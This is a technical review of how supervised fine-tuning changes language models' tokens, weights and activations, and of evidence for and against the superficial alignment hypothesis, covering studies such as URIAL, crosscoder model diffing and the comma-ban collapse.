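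FoReaL-Decoding, which pairs a large reasoning model with a small model, provides some evidence on whether the changed tokens account for the change in behaviour. The large model writes the first few tokens of a sentence and continues until the small model would have chosen the same token several times in a row. The small model then finishes the sentence. The small model may also write whole sentences, chosen at random. On four sets of mathematics and science problems, the pair kept 86 to 100 percent of the large model's performance and cut the estimated computation by 30 to 50 percent.

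The openings of sentences therefore seem to steer much of the reasoning, as the RLVR swaps suggest. However, the saving is at most half, so the large model still does much of the work, and it has more knowledge from pretraining than the small one. The small model can also be a reasoning model that has already had the same kind of training. Letting a 32-billion-parameter base model finish the sentences would be a fairer test of how much of SFT's effect comes from the openings.

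## What changes in the weights and activations

Counting changed tokens measures differences in a model's output, but fine-tuning changes the network that produces it. A language model is a stack of layers, often a few dozen. For every token the model reads, each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below and adjusts it, and the top layer's list determines the logits for the next token. These lists are the model's activations, and they vary with the text. The weights are the numbers that control the adjustments. They change during training and stay fixed when the model is in use. Fine-tuning can alter most of the weights and shift the activations at every position while leaving nearly all the token choices unchanged.

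### Why token choices can survive an internal change

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the base model's probabilities for its two leading tokens, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the amounts by which tuning changes their logits. The second token overtakes the first only if

$$\delta_2-\delta_1>\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of the base model's second most likely token by 0.5, relative to the most likely one, at every position. Where the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, the logits differ by 4.6, so the choice stays the same. It also stays the same at 0.60 and 0.30, where the difference is 0.69. At 0.41 and 0.40 the difference is only 0.02, so the choice changes. If one position in ten has candidates this close, greedy decoding changes 10 percent of the tokens, even though the logits shifted equally at every position. The number of changed tokens therefore depends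 partly on how often the base model's top two candidates were nearly tied.

An internal change may also affect the output only in certain contexts. If tuning teaches a model to detect requests for dangerous chemicals, a test on a thousand recipe requests may find no changed tokens. Some weight changes have no effect in any context. For example, doubling the weights that produce a value and halving those that multiply it can leave every output the same.

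Many changed tokens don't necessarily mean a large change to the network, either. Adding a fixed amount to one token's logit is a tiny change, but it could alter the text at many positions.

### Resetting weights after training

Ye and colleagues tested how much of the weight change a tuned model needs. They fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on the factual questions described earlier, grouped by how well the base model knew the answers. With Llama 3, accuracy peaked at 240 training examples. They report that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14 percent worse than models trained on 240, but this comparison varies the kind of data as well as the amount. Llama 3 8B scored 13.7 points lower after training on 1,920 unknown facts than after training on 240 facts that it already got right a quarter to half of the time. When both training sets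 contained unknown facts, the difference was 8.9 points.

They then reset some of the tuned weights to their original values. If $p_i$ is a weight before training and $s_i$ the same weight afterwards, its relative change is

$$r_i=\frac{|s_i-p_i|}{|p_i|}$$

They ranked all the weights by $r_i$ and reset the highest-ranked ones, increasing the share each time. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after training on 1,920 examples from three of the five groups.

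| Weights reset | Summed relative change undone | Unknown facts | Facts right a quarter to half of the time | Best-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 45.0 | 58.8 | 55.2 |
| 1% | 71% | 46.7 | 59.9 | 55.9 |
| 20% | 92% | 54.8 | 62.2 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 96–97% | 55.4 | 60.0 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 99% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90 percent of parameter updates do not contribute to knowledge. The 90 percent is a share of the summed relative change, which they undid by resetting 20 percent of the weights to their old values. It does not mean that 90 percent of the weights could be reset. In the two groups that the table leaves out, resetting 40 percent of the weights already cut accuracy to 22 and 7 percent.

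Relative change also exaggerates the movement of weights that started near zero. A weight that goes from 0.000001 to 0.0001 has a relative change of 99. One that goes from 0.05 to 0.06 moves about a hundred times as far but has a relative change of only 0.2. The last two rows of the table show how poorly the measure tracks importance. Resetting 60 percent of the weights instead of 40 undid only another 2 or 3 percent of the summed change, but accuracy collapsed. The model may have lost only the ability to give a short answer in the trained format, an ability base models often lack.

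Even so, a gain of almost ten points from resetting weights is good evidence that some of SFT's changes harmed factual recall. In the middle group, resetting 20 percent of the weights also raised accuracy on the training questions from 83.4 to 89.1 percent, so the resets did not just erase what the model had learned. For unknown facts, training accuracy fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.2 percent, so some of the reset updates had probably helped the model memorise those facts. On school mathematics, resetting 10 percent of the weights raised accuracy from 57.7 to 59.6 percent.

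In the token-level analysis described earlier, larger shifts at the first answer token were associated with lower accuracy on well-known facts. That analysis covers the tuned models before any reset, so we can't use it to identify which weights caused the shift at a particular token.

### Which layers change

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to versions that had received only SFT. One of their measures equals 1 when two models arrange the same texts in the same way internally. Between the base and SFT versions of the largest OLMo model, it stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer.

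The weights followed a similar pattern in models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned themselves. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, the weight change roughly doubled from the early layers to the last. This measurement covers only the attention matrices, which carry information between positions, and not the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately and contain about four fifths of the weights in a layer of Llama 3 8B.

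The last layers may change most because they turn the model's representation of the text into a specific next token. When Zhao and colleagues tried to read the next token directly from each layer of the largest model, they succeeded less than 5 percent of the time through the first 50 layers. In later layers, accuracy rose above 60 percent on MMLU text. A change in wording would therefore appear in the later layers even if it originated in earlier ones.

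The layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. On OLMo 2 7B, LoRA applied to only one fifth of the layers, near the middle, scored 37.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 28 percent for LoRA in all layers. Training only the first or last fifth generally did worse. Zhao and colleagues also moved blocks of layers between base and tuned models, but this gives little evidence about where new abilities lie, because scores changed by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points in their MMLU example with the 13-billion-parameter model.

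Ye and colleagues found a different pattern in Llama 3 8B. The changes they call redundant were spread almost evenly, with 3.8 percent in the lowest of the 32 layers and 2.8 percent in the highest. Yet resetting the four lowest layers cut accuracy to below 22 percent in four of the five training groups, while resetting four middle layers usually made little difference. The two studies disagree partly because Zhao and colleagues measure the absolute size of weight changes and Ye and colleagues measure the relative size. A small change in a low layer can also have a large effect, because every later layer builds on it. Neither group traced a changed response token back to a layer.

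### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Comparing whole lists of activations shows how much they changed but not what the change means. A single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, which it learns from examples. If $h$ is the list of activations, then

$$h\approx b+\sum_j f_j d_j$$

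Each $d_j$ is a pattern called a feature, $f_j$ is that feature's strength in the current text, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Nearly all the strengths are zero at any one position. Researchers find out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which its strength is highest. One feature might be strongest in apologies and another in Python code.

A crosscoder extends this to two models that read the same text. Each feature has a single strength $f_j$ but a separate pattern for each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the base pattern has length zero, the base model appears not to use the feature. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method and used this test to find "chat-only" features, which looked like concepts that tuning had added.

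In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that the standard crosscoder method wrongly identifies many features as unique to the chat model. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, which Google trained with both SFT and RLHF, using activations from layer 13 of 26. The crosscoder classified 3,176 features as chat-only, but most were also present in the base model.

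The cause is the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. For each feature, the standard crosscoder pays

$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

where the double bars denote length. A simplified case shows how this can erase a feature from the base model. Let $a$ be the true amount of a feature in one model's activations and $c$ the amount that the crosscoder records. If training minimises $(a-c)^2+\lambda c$, the best value of $c$ is $a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.5$, a feature present at 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets recorded as 0.75 and 0. It looks as though it exists only in the chat model.

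The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one shared feature or with two separate features, one for each model. A shared feature with strength 1 and two patterns of length 1 has a penalty of 2, and the two separate features have a penalty of 1 each. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features with identical directions.

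They replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features in each batch of text, an average of 100 per position, and sets the others to zero. This rule doesn't penalize weak patterns for their length, and it counts a shared concept as one active feature instead of two. They then calculated how much of each chat-only pattern was present in the base model's activations, and found little for most of the new crosscoder's chat-only features.

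The features that passed are also easier to interpret. One responds to "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" but not to the true statement that it is in Paris. Another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?", and several respond to different grounds for refusal. Minder and colleagues say they can't tell whether tuning created these features or made the chat model use existing ones in new contexts. The second possibility would fit the view that alignment mostly selects from what a base model already has.

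They tested whether the features affect the output by adding some of them to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's upper layers, and measuring the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions. Over the second to tenth response tokens, adding the more chat-specific half of the features reduced this divergence by 50 percent, while adding the less specific half reduced it by 6 percent. These are averages over many responses, so they show that the features influence early tokens in general but don't explain why any particular token changed.

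The crosscoder's dictionary also does not capture much of the internal change. Using all its features removed 59 percent of the gap over full responses, while using the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct removed slightly more.

### Changes at the template tokens

Many of the chat-only features are strongest on the tokens that make up the chat template. Minder and colleagues found that 40 percent of these features were active mainly on template tokens, and 67 percent had at least a third of their activity there. They also ran the chat model's upper layers on the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The result matched the chat model's normal predictions about as well as when they used the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly better.

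Most template tokens come before the response, so a comparison of response tokens leaves them out. Later positions can still attend to their activations, which may already encode that the user's request is harmful or rests on a false claim before the model writes its first word. A large internal change at a few prompt positions can therefore alter only a word or two of the response.

Some of the concentration may arise because these markers are unfamiliar to a base model, so the chat model had to learn what they mean. A feature that is active on a marker could just represent the start of the assistant's turn.

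### Tracing a changed token to a feature

A crosscoder has to represent what the two models share as well as how they differ. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) instead subtracts the base model's activations from the chat model's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference. On the same Gemma models, the autoencoder removed 88 percent of the KL gap, compared with 60 percent for the crosscoder. With a dictionary of only 2,304 features, it still removed 82 percent. This test also averages over tokens, so it measures how much of the behavioural difference the autoencoder captures, but not which feature changed which word.

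Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, used the same kind of autoencoder to explain individual tokens. They began with a position where the two models' predictions differed sharply, then calculated how adding a little of each feature to the base model would change the KL divergence there:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\lambda,v)\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\big)$$

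Here $v$ is the feature's pattern and $\lambda$ is the amount added. The feature with the most negative value brings the base model closest to the chat model per unit added.

In the paper's main example, the chat model was responding to an inappropriate prompt that contained a phrase to translate. At one point it wrote "you", where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. For "you" to become the more likely token, its logit had to rise by at least 4.6 relative to the quotation mark's. The base model translated the phrase in 92 percent of attempts when it continued from the quotation mark, compared with 71 percent when it continued from "you".

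Adding the selected feature to the base model's activations raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence at that position. The other half must have come from something else. This is the only study here that links an internal difference to a particular changed token. It shows that the feature is enough to produce the token. To show that the chat model depends on the feature, the researchers would also have to remove it from that model and see whether "you" disappears.

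Another feature seems to suppress a word. A hybrid model, built from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers above that, continued "I'm here to help with any questions" with "or concerns" in 42 percent of 1,000 attempts. Adding the feature cut this to 2 percent, and the model wrote "you have" or "you might" more often. Researchers looking for behaviour that tuning adds could easily overlook such a feature.

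Aranguri and colleagues spent two weeks on this work and call it preliminary. A few well-chosen tokens aren't enough to tell whether most changed tokens each depend on one main feature or on many small shifts.

### Changes that the tokens may not show

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that activations can look stable while the features in them change a lot. Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools.

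He compared the activations before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.96 or above in all three layers he examined. He then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. In layer 22 of 26, the similarity of the feature strengths was lower, at 0.56 for the sentence task and about 0.71 for mathematics and refusals.

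The two results conflict less than they seem to. At a cosine similarity of 0.96, the part of the new list at right angles to the old one is still 28 percent of the new list's length. Features also have thresholds, so a small shift can switch one on or off. The autoencoder may also describe the tuned model's activations less well because it never trained on them. The fall therefore does not directly measure how many concepts changed.

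Chopra also concludes that safety training mostly affects early layers, but the evidence is weak. He counts 30 disrupted features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, whereas the other tasks disrupted at least as many in layer 22 as in layer 7. The method appears to list ten features for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these counts reflect only three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. His similarity figures suggest the opposite, since refusal training changed both activations and features more in layer 22 than in layer 7. He notes that the results cover one model size and depend on the quality of the available autoencoders. He did not compare response tokens, so it is unclear whether these internal changes altered the model's wording.

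Fine-tuning can also change a model's activations on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, such as invented facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few tokens. For the baking model, a tool that converts activations into related words turned this average into words such as "Cake" and "Culinary".

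Adding the average difference to the tuned model's activations during ordinary chat prompts moved its responses towards the subject and format of the training data. Such traces appeared in 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent given this information was better at identifying what a model had been trained for than an agent that could only question the models.

The words from the conversion tool describe the activations and aren't tokens that the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't identify any changed response tokens. A tuned model might continue most of those web texts exactly as before. The experiment does show that activations can carry information about the training subject even when the text is unrelated to it.

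The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, or learning the training set too closely. Training on fewer examples weakened the traces, but the models also learned the false facts less well. In a test on one model, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text removed the detectable trace. The researchers therefore caution that narrowly trained models may not realistically represent the effects of broad training. A chat assistant's training data covers many subjects, so it may leave no single topic to read from the activations, even if it changes them just as much.

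## Whether alignment is superficial

The superficial alignment hypothesis combines several claims, and researchers on both sides often test one and draw a conclusion about all of them. A low count of changed tokens is relevant to only some of these claims.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

| Claim | How to test it | What a low count of changed tokens adds |
|---|---|---|
| The base model already had the knowledge | try to get the same content from the base model without tuning | some support, if the words that carry the content are unshifted |
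| Little data or information is needed to bring it out | look for the smallest dataset, prompt or program that does so | almost nothing |
| Tuning teaches only style | check whether content and accuracy change too | some support, if the shifted tokens are stylistic and don't redirect the content |
| What tuning teaches is easily undone | try to remove it with further training or with prompts | almost nothing |

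The number of changed tokens is a poor guide to how much information tuning adds. The 16-character instruction "Answer in French" changes nearly every token of a response. Teaching a model the birthplaces of 10,000 obscure people may change only a word or two per answer, but the training data must include a separate fact for each person.

Counts also don't measure how easily further training can undo a change, which probably differs between models. In the refusal experiments described earlier, SFT on dialogue summaries considerably weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat but barely affected those of the tuned Gemma model.

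The counts are more direct evidence about knowledge and style, but even there, a low count of shifted tokens doesn't show that tuning had little effect, because each token affects the ones after it. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on five choices of method. At each choice the base model ranks the right word second, with a probability of 0.3, and tuning raises this to 0.95. The chance of getting all five right rises from 0.2 percent to 77 percent. If the two models' top choices match everywhere else, 99.5 percent of positions are unshifted and none counts as shifted. In token-swap tests on mathematics with real models, a few percent of the tokens similarly accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

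Whether the model in this example has gained an ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined. The base model could already write the correct solution, but would do so only about once in 400 attempts. Defenders of the hypothesis tend to ask whether a base model can be led to an answer, while critics ask whether it gives that answer reliably, so both can be right about the same pair of models.

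### Prompting instead of tuning

If tuning mostly selects a way of responding, a prompt might select it too. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token text placed before every request to a base model. It starts with a system prompt, adapted from the one for Llama 2-Chat, that describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Then come three questions with example answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money.

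Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT. A typical answer addresses the question, gives a numbered list and ends with a friendly summary. In the answer about torture, the assistant declines, sympathises with the user and suggests lawful alternatives. The model's weights do not change.

GPT-4 also graded clarity, factuality, depth and engagement from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages over these four grades and the helpfulness and safety grades given earlier.

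| Base model | Without examples | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (Llama 2-Chat, SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (Mistral-Instruct, SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (Llama 2-Chat, SFT and RLHF) |

GPT-4 scored 4.80. The style of the examples made a large difference. Llama 2 7B averaged 3.18 with three plainly written examples and 3.72 with three examples chosen for each request from a collection of 800,000. Mistral scored 4.64 with a different set of three restyled examples, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of questions.

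Polished presentation raises the averages, since clarity and engagement count as much as factuality. But Llama 2 7B's factuality score also rose, from 3.14 to 4.16, close to the 4.26 of Llama 2-Chat. Three examples on unrelated subjects can't have supplied those facts, so this is good evidence that the knowledge was already in the base model. Tuning may even hide some of that knowledge. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-Instruct answered no, whereas the Mistral base model with URIAL gave the new name.

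### Where prompting falls short

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared URIAL with tuned models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
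| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Lin and colleagues had tested the models in the first two rows, and on first answers URIAL still scores higher than tuning for those models. With the newer models, it scores well below tuning. The URIAL scores in the first four rows come from Lin and colleagues' own code repository, so careless use by critics does not explain the gap.

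Lin and colleagues had expected tuning to matter less as base models improved. But from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the tuned model's first-answer score rose by 1.59 points and the prompted base model's by only 0.10. These scores don't show whether Meta's later tuning added abilities or the fixed prompt fails to bring out what the better base model can do.

Part of the gap on follow-up questions comes from the prompt, because none of URIAL's examples includes a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each of the three examples, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-part examples raised it to 6.71, closing more than half of the gap with the tuned model.

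They also found that much of URIAL's success depends on how the program picks tokens. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, and with those settings Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that hand-written rules improved a base model partly by penalising repetition. The base model's answers got much worse with unrestricted random sampling, while the tuned model's scores barely depended on the settings.

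Tuning makes good answers more reliable under random sampling. Base rank (a token's position in the base model's ranking of possible next tokens) doesn't measure this benefit where tuning only makes the base model's top-ranked token more probable. Someone who uses greedy decoding may therefore reasonably find tuning superficial, even though sampling from the same two models shows a large difference.

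Another experiment separated the style of the examples from their content. The table gives first-answer scores with three examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| questions with their answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| answers without the questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| each question with the answer to another | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| answers from a different category of task | 4.13 | 3.73 |

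Prompts with only example answers worked almost as well as prompts with both questions and answers, as one would expect if the prompt mainly shows what a good answer looks like. But prompts that paired questions with mismatched answers worked worse than prompts with no examples, so the base model picks up both the tone of an answer and how it relates to its question.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that one prompt's failure is weak evidence against it, because a better prompt may exist. Zhao and colleagues found better ones. Adding three more examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-answer score to 7.81, not far below the tuned model's 8.27. But they chose these examples by their effect on MT-Bench scores, so the result probably overstates how well the prompt would do on new questions. Without such a search, adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

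The official tuned models also learned from far more data than fits in a prompt. To make the comparison fairer, Zhao and colleagues used the same sets of 3 to 4,000 examples for prompting and SFT. With high-quality data, the two methods scored almost the same on first answers. On follow-ups, SFT was clearly better, and prompting did worse than the base model with no examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prompting makes the model follow the style of the examples too closely. So a small amount of data can improve single answers a lot without any change to the weights, but changing the weights helps the behaviour generalise better to new situations.

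### What base models can be led to say

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the content of base and tuned answers more closely. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and the tuned versions of both on 434 questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's data.

The Llama 2 base model's answers to the disputed questions averaged 37 words and usually took one side, while Llama 2-Chat's averaged 412 words and mostly presented both. Material that appeared in a base answer but not in the tuned model's was usually unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning filters out poor content and gathers into one response the useful points that a base model spreads over several. This is a larger change than adding a polite opening, because a user learns more from a single answer, but it doesn't require new knowledge.

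They then tried to make the base model reproduce the tuned model's answers. To measure success, they reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems, without common words such as "the", and computed

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two answers have 100 stems each and share 50, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Pairs of Llama 2-Chat answers to the same disputed question had an average similarity of 0.36. The table shows how similar other answers to those questions were to Llama 2-Chat's.

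| Source of the answers | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| base model, no examples | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| base model with URIAL | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| base model, shown Llama 2-Chat's answers to similar questions | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| base model, also given a summary of the answer it should match | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The summary prompt combines summaries with URIAL's three questions and Llama 2-Chat's answers to them. On the open-ended questions, the base model's answers with this prompt had a similarity score of 0.33 with Llama 2-Chat's, compared with 0.34 between two Llama 2-Chat answers. Lake and colleagues conclude that a base model's answers can be as similar to a tuned model's as the tuned model's are to each other, and that tuning captures useful behaviour of the base model without extending it.

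This comparison favors the base model, because its scores of 0.31 and 0.33 are the best of five attempts, whereas the tuned model's 0.36 and 0.34 are averages. On disputed questions, the base model's average similarity is 0.25, compared with 0.36 for the tuned model. GPT-4 also wrote the summaries from the answers that the base model was supposed to match, so the prompt included some of the content. Word overlap isn't a demanding test either, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, an unrelated model given no hints, reached 0.29 on the open-ended questions.

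Lake and colleagues can answer that they asked only whether *some* of the base model's responses come close, because a base model will always vary more. That fairly tests whether the base model can produce the content, but not whether it usually does. With the summary in the prompt, the base model also scored lower than Llama 2-Chat on disputed questions, with 4.38 against 4.78 for helpfulness and 3.99 against 4.48 for depth.

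Given the study's results, these tuned models' answers probably contain little that their base models couldn't supply. But the study covers only models of at most 7 billion parameters and questions that depend on general knowledge and opinion. It doesn't test long reasoning, where developers have since concentrated their tuning.

### Measuring superficiality by program length

Critics of the idea that alignment is superficial have found their clearest evidence in reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues found that a model's reasoning keeps improving with more fine-tuning examples after its style has levelled off. They argue that if pretraining had already supplied the whole ability, a few examples should be enough to bring it out.

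*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, from February 2026, replies that the original hypothesis never stated how good the performance had to be. It proposes a definition that does. The complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a pretrained model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

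$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any working program gives an upper limit. The researchers built programs that contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of added weights such as LoRA. They compressed text with the model's own predictions, so a token with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is its training loss converted from nats to bits. The six response tokens in the "Canberra" example, with a loss of 7.19 nats, would take about 10.4 bits. A response to which the base model assigns high probability therefore takes few bits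 to store.

The table gives some of their estimates for school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Pretrained model | Task | Score reached | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 78.4% | about 151 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6%, the highest found | 5 × 10⁶ bits (625 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 68.5%, the highest found | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3.1 megabytes) |
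| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | highest found | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) |

Without such programs, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A few hundred bytes can therefore bring out a great deal of mathematical ability, while the last few points may take hundreds or thousands of times as much information. This reconciles some of the earlier findings, because Lin and colleagues studied what a very short program can do, while Raghavendra and colleagues studied how much more it takes to reach the best performance.

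The SmolLM3 estimate is probably far too high. The estimated program is about as long as a complete new set of weights, which takes 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits (three billion weights at 16 bits each). The largest training set in the study takes only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should reach roughly the same score with far fewer bits.

Comparisons with fully post-trained models provide evidence for both sides. After post-training, making programs longer than about 10⁴ bits barely improved performance, so post-training had made high performance very easy to reach. But it also raised the best score that any program reached with SmolLM3, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval. The post-training data included the training sets for both benchmarks, which may explain part of the increase.

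The proposal makes the claim about information measurable, but it doesn't settle whether alignment is superficial. It sets no limit for a "short" program or a "high" score, because the researchers see no principled way to choose one. It measures the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, so a 545-byte prompt could have taken a long search to find. The definition also drops the distinction between style and knowledge, since a short program might set a format or teach a compact new method.

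Critics who want to keep that distinction need another test. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* discusses one from 2025 by Chen and colleagues, who call knowledge superficial if retraining only the model's output layer brings it out. Mathematical reasoning isn't superficial by this test. The paper replies that training the output layer produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that there is no reason to count only what a single layer can read out. Chen and colleagues define "superficial" by where in the network the change sits, while the paper's newer definition is based on how much information the change takes.

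### What happens when a tuned model can't use commas

*One Token Away from Collapse*, from April 2026, found that forbidding one element of a tuned model's style can remove much of the content of its answers. If tuning added only a style to existing knowledge, most of the content should survive. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 685 tokens when asked to explain gradient descent, a method for training neural networks, but 297 when the prompt also included "Do not use any commas in your response". (An appendix gives the same two figures as averages over many answers.) Ten human evaluators found a loss similar to the one in GPT-4o-mini's ratings, described earlier in the discussion of stylistic tokens.

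The constrained answers had fewer facts as well as fewer words. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in three models' unconstrained answers to eight questions, then looked for them in 192 constrained versions, generously accepting paraphrases. It found only 49.8 percent of them. When bullet points and lists were banned, answers kept 89 percent of their length but only 58 percent of their claims, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

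The models still had the missing knowledge. In a two-pass test, each model first answered freely and then rewrote its answer without commas or without the word "the". The table shows how much of the first answer's length remained after the rewrite.

| Tuned model | Constraint given with the question | Free answer, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
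| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

The researchers call this a failure of planning, because the models can write a long answer under the constraint when they rewrite a draft, but don't when they answer without one. One weakness of the test is that it measures length instead of quality. Another is that the instruction to rewrite also asked the model to stay comprehensive, and the same request in the original prompt might have recovered some of the loss without a draft.

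Their main evidence that tuning causes the problem comes from base models. Under the same eight constraints, GPT-4o's ratings of comprehensiveness changed as follows.

| Model family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7% | −48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% |
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% |

The base models show no consistent collapse, but the contrast with the tuned models is weaker than it first appears. For Mistral, the difference is only six points. The average for the Llama base model combines gains under some bans on lists with losses of 18 percent without commas and 23 percent without "the". Base models also started with ratings of about 6, compared with 8 to 9 for tuned models, so their ratings had less room to fall. The study reports how often two of the tuned models obeyed the constraints but not how often the base models did, and a base model that ignored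 a ban on commas would keep its answer intact.

The researchers also looked for the plan inside the models. They trained a probe, a linear formula, to predict the length of an answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They scored it with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average length, and negative for a worse one. $R^2$ was between 0.51 and 0.94 for five tuned models, with higher values for those that collapsed more, and negative for the two base models.

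The probe may have detected the ban rather than a plan for the response. A third of the prompts had no constraint, and the rest banned either commas or "the". If unconstrained answers averaged 400 words and constrained ones 50, with a standard deviation of 80 words within each group, a probe that only recognised whether the prompt contained a ban would reach an $R^2$ of 0.81. If constrained answers averaged 200 words, the same probe would reach 0.58. So $R^2$ would rise with the severity of the collapse even if the activations held no other information about length. In Qwen 2.5, the model that collapsed most, $R^2$ was already 0.77 at the lowest layer tested. The negative values for base models are also weak evidence, because those probes had only 30 examples each.

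The study offers another argument for a learned plan, based on how predictable the answers are. Qwen's short constrained answers had a perplexity of 5.6 under its base model, which makes them slightly less predictable than the longer rewrites, at 5.1. The researchers conclude that the tuned model isn't simply choosing the more probable text. But perplexity is an average per token. In one example, a constrained answer about vaccines has 55 words and its rewrite has 323. If each word were one token with the average perplexity, the short answer would be far more probable as a whole, with a log-probability of about −95 compared with about −526 for the long one.

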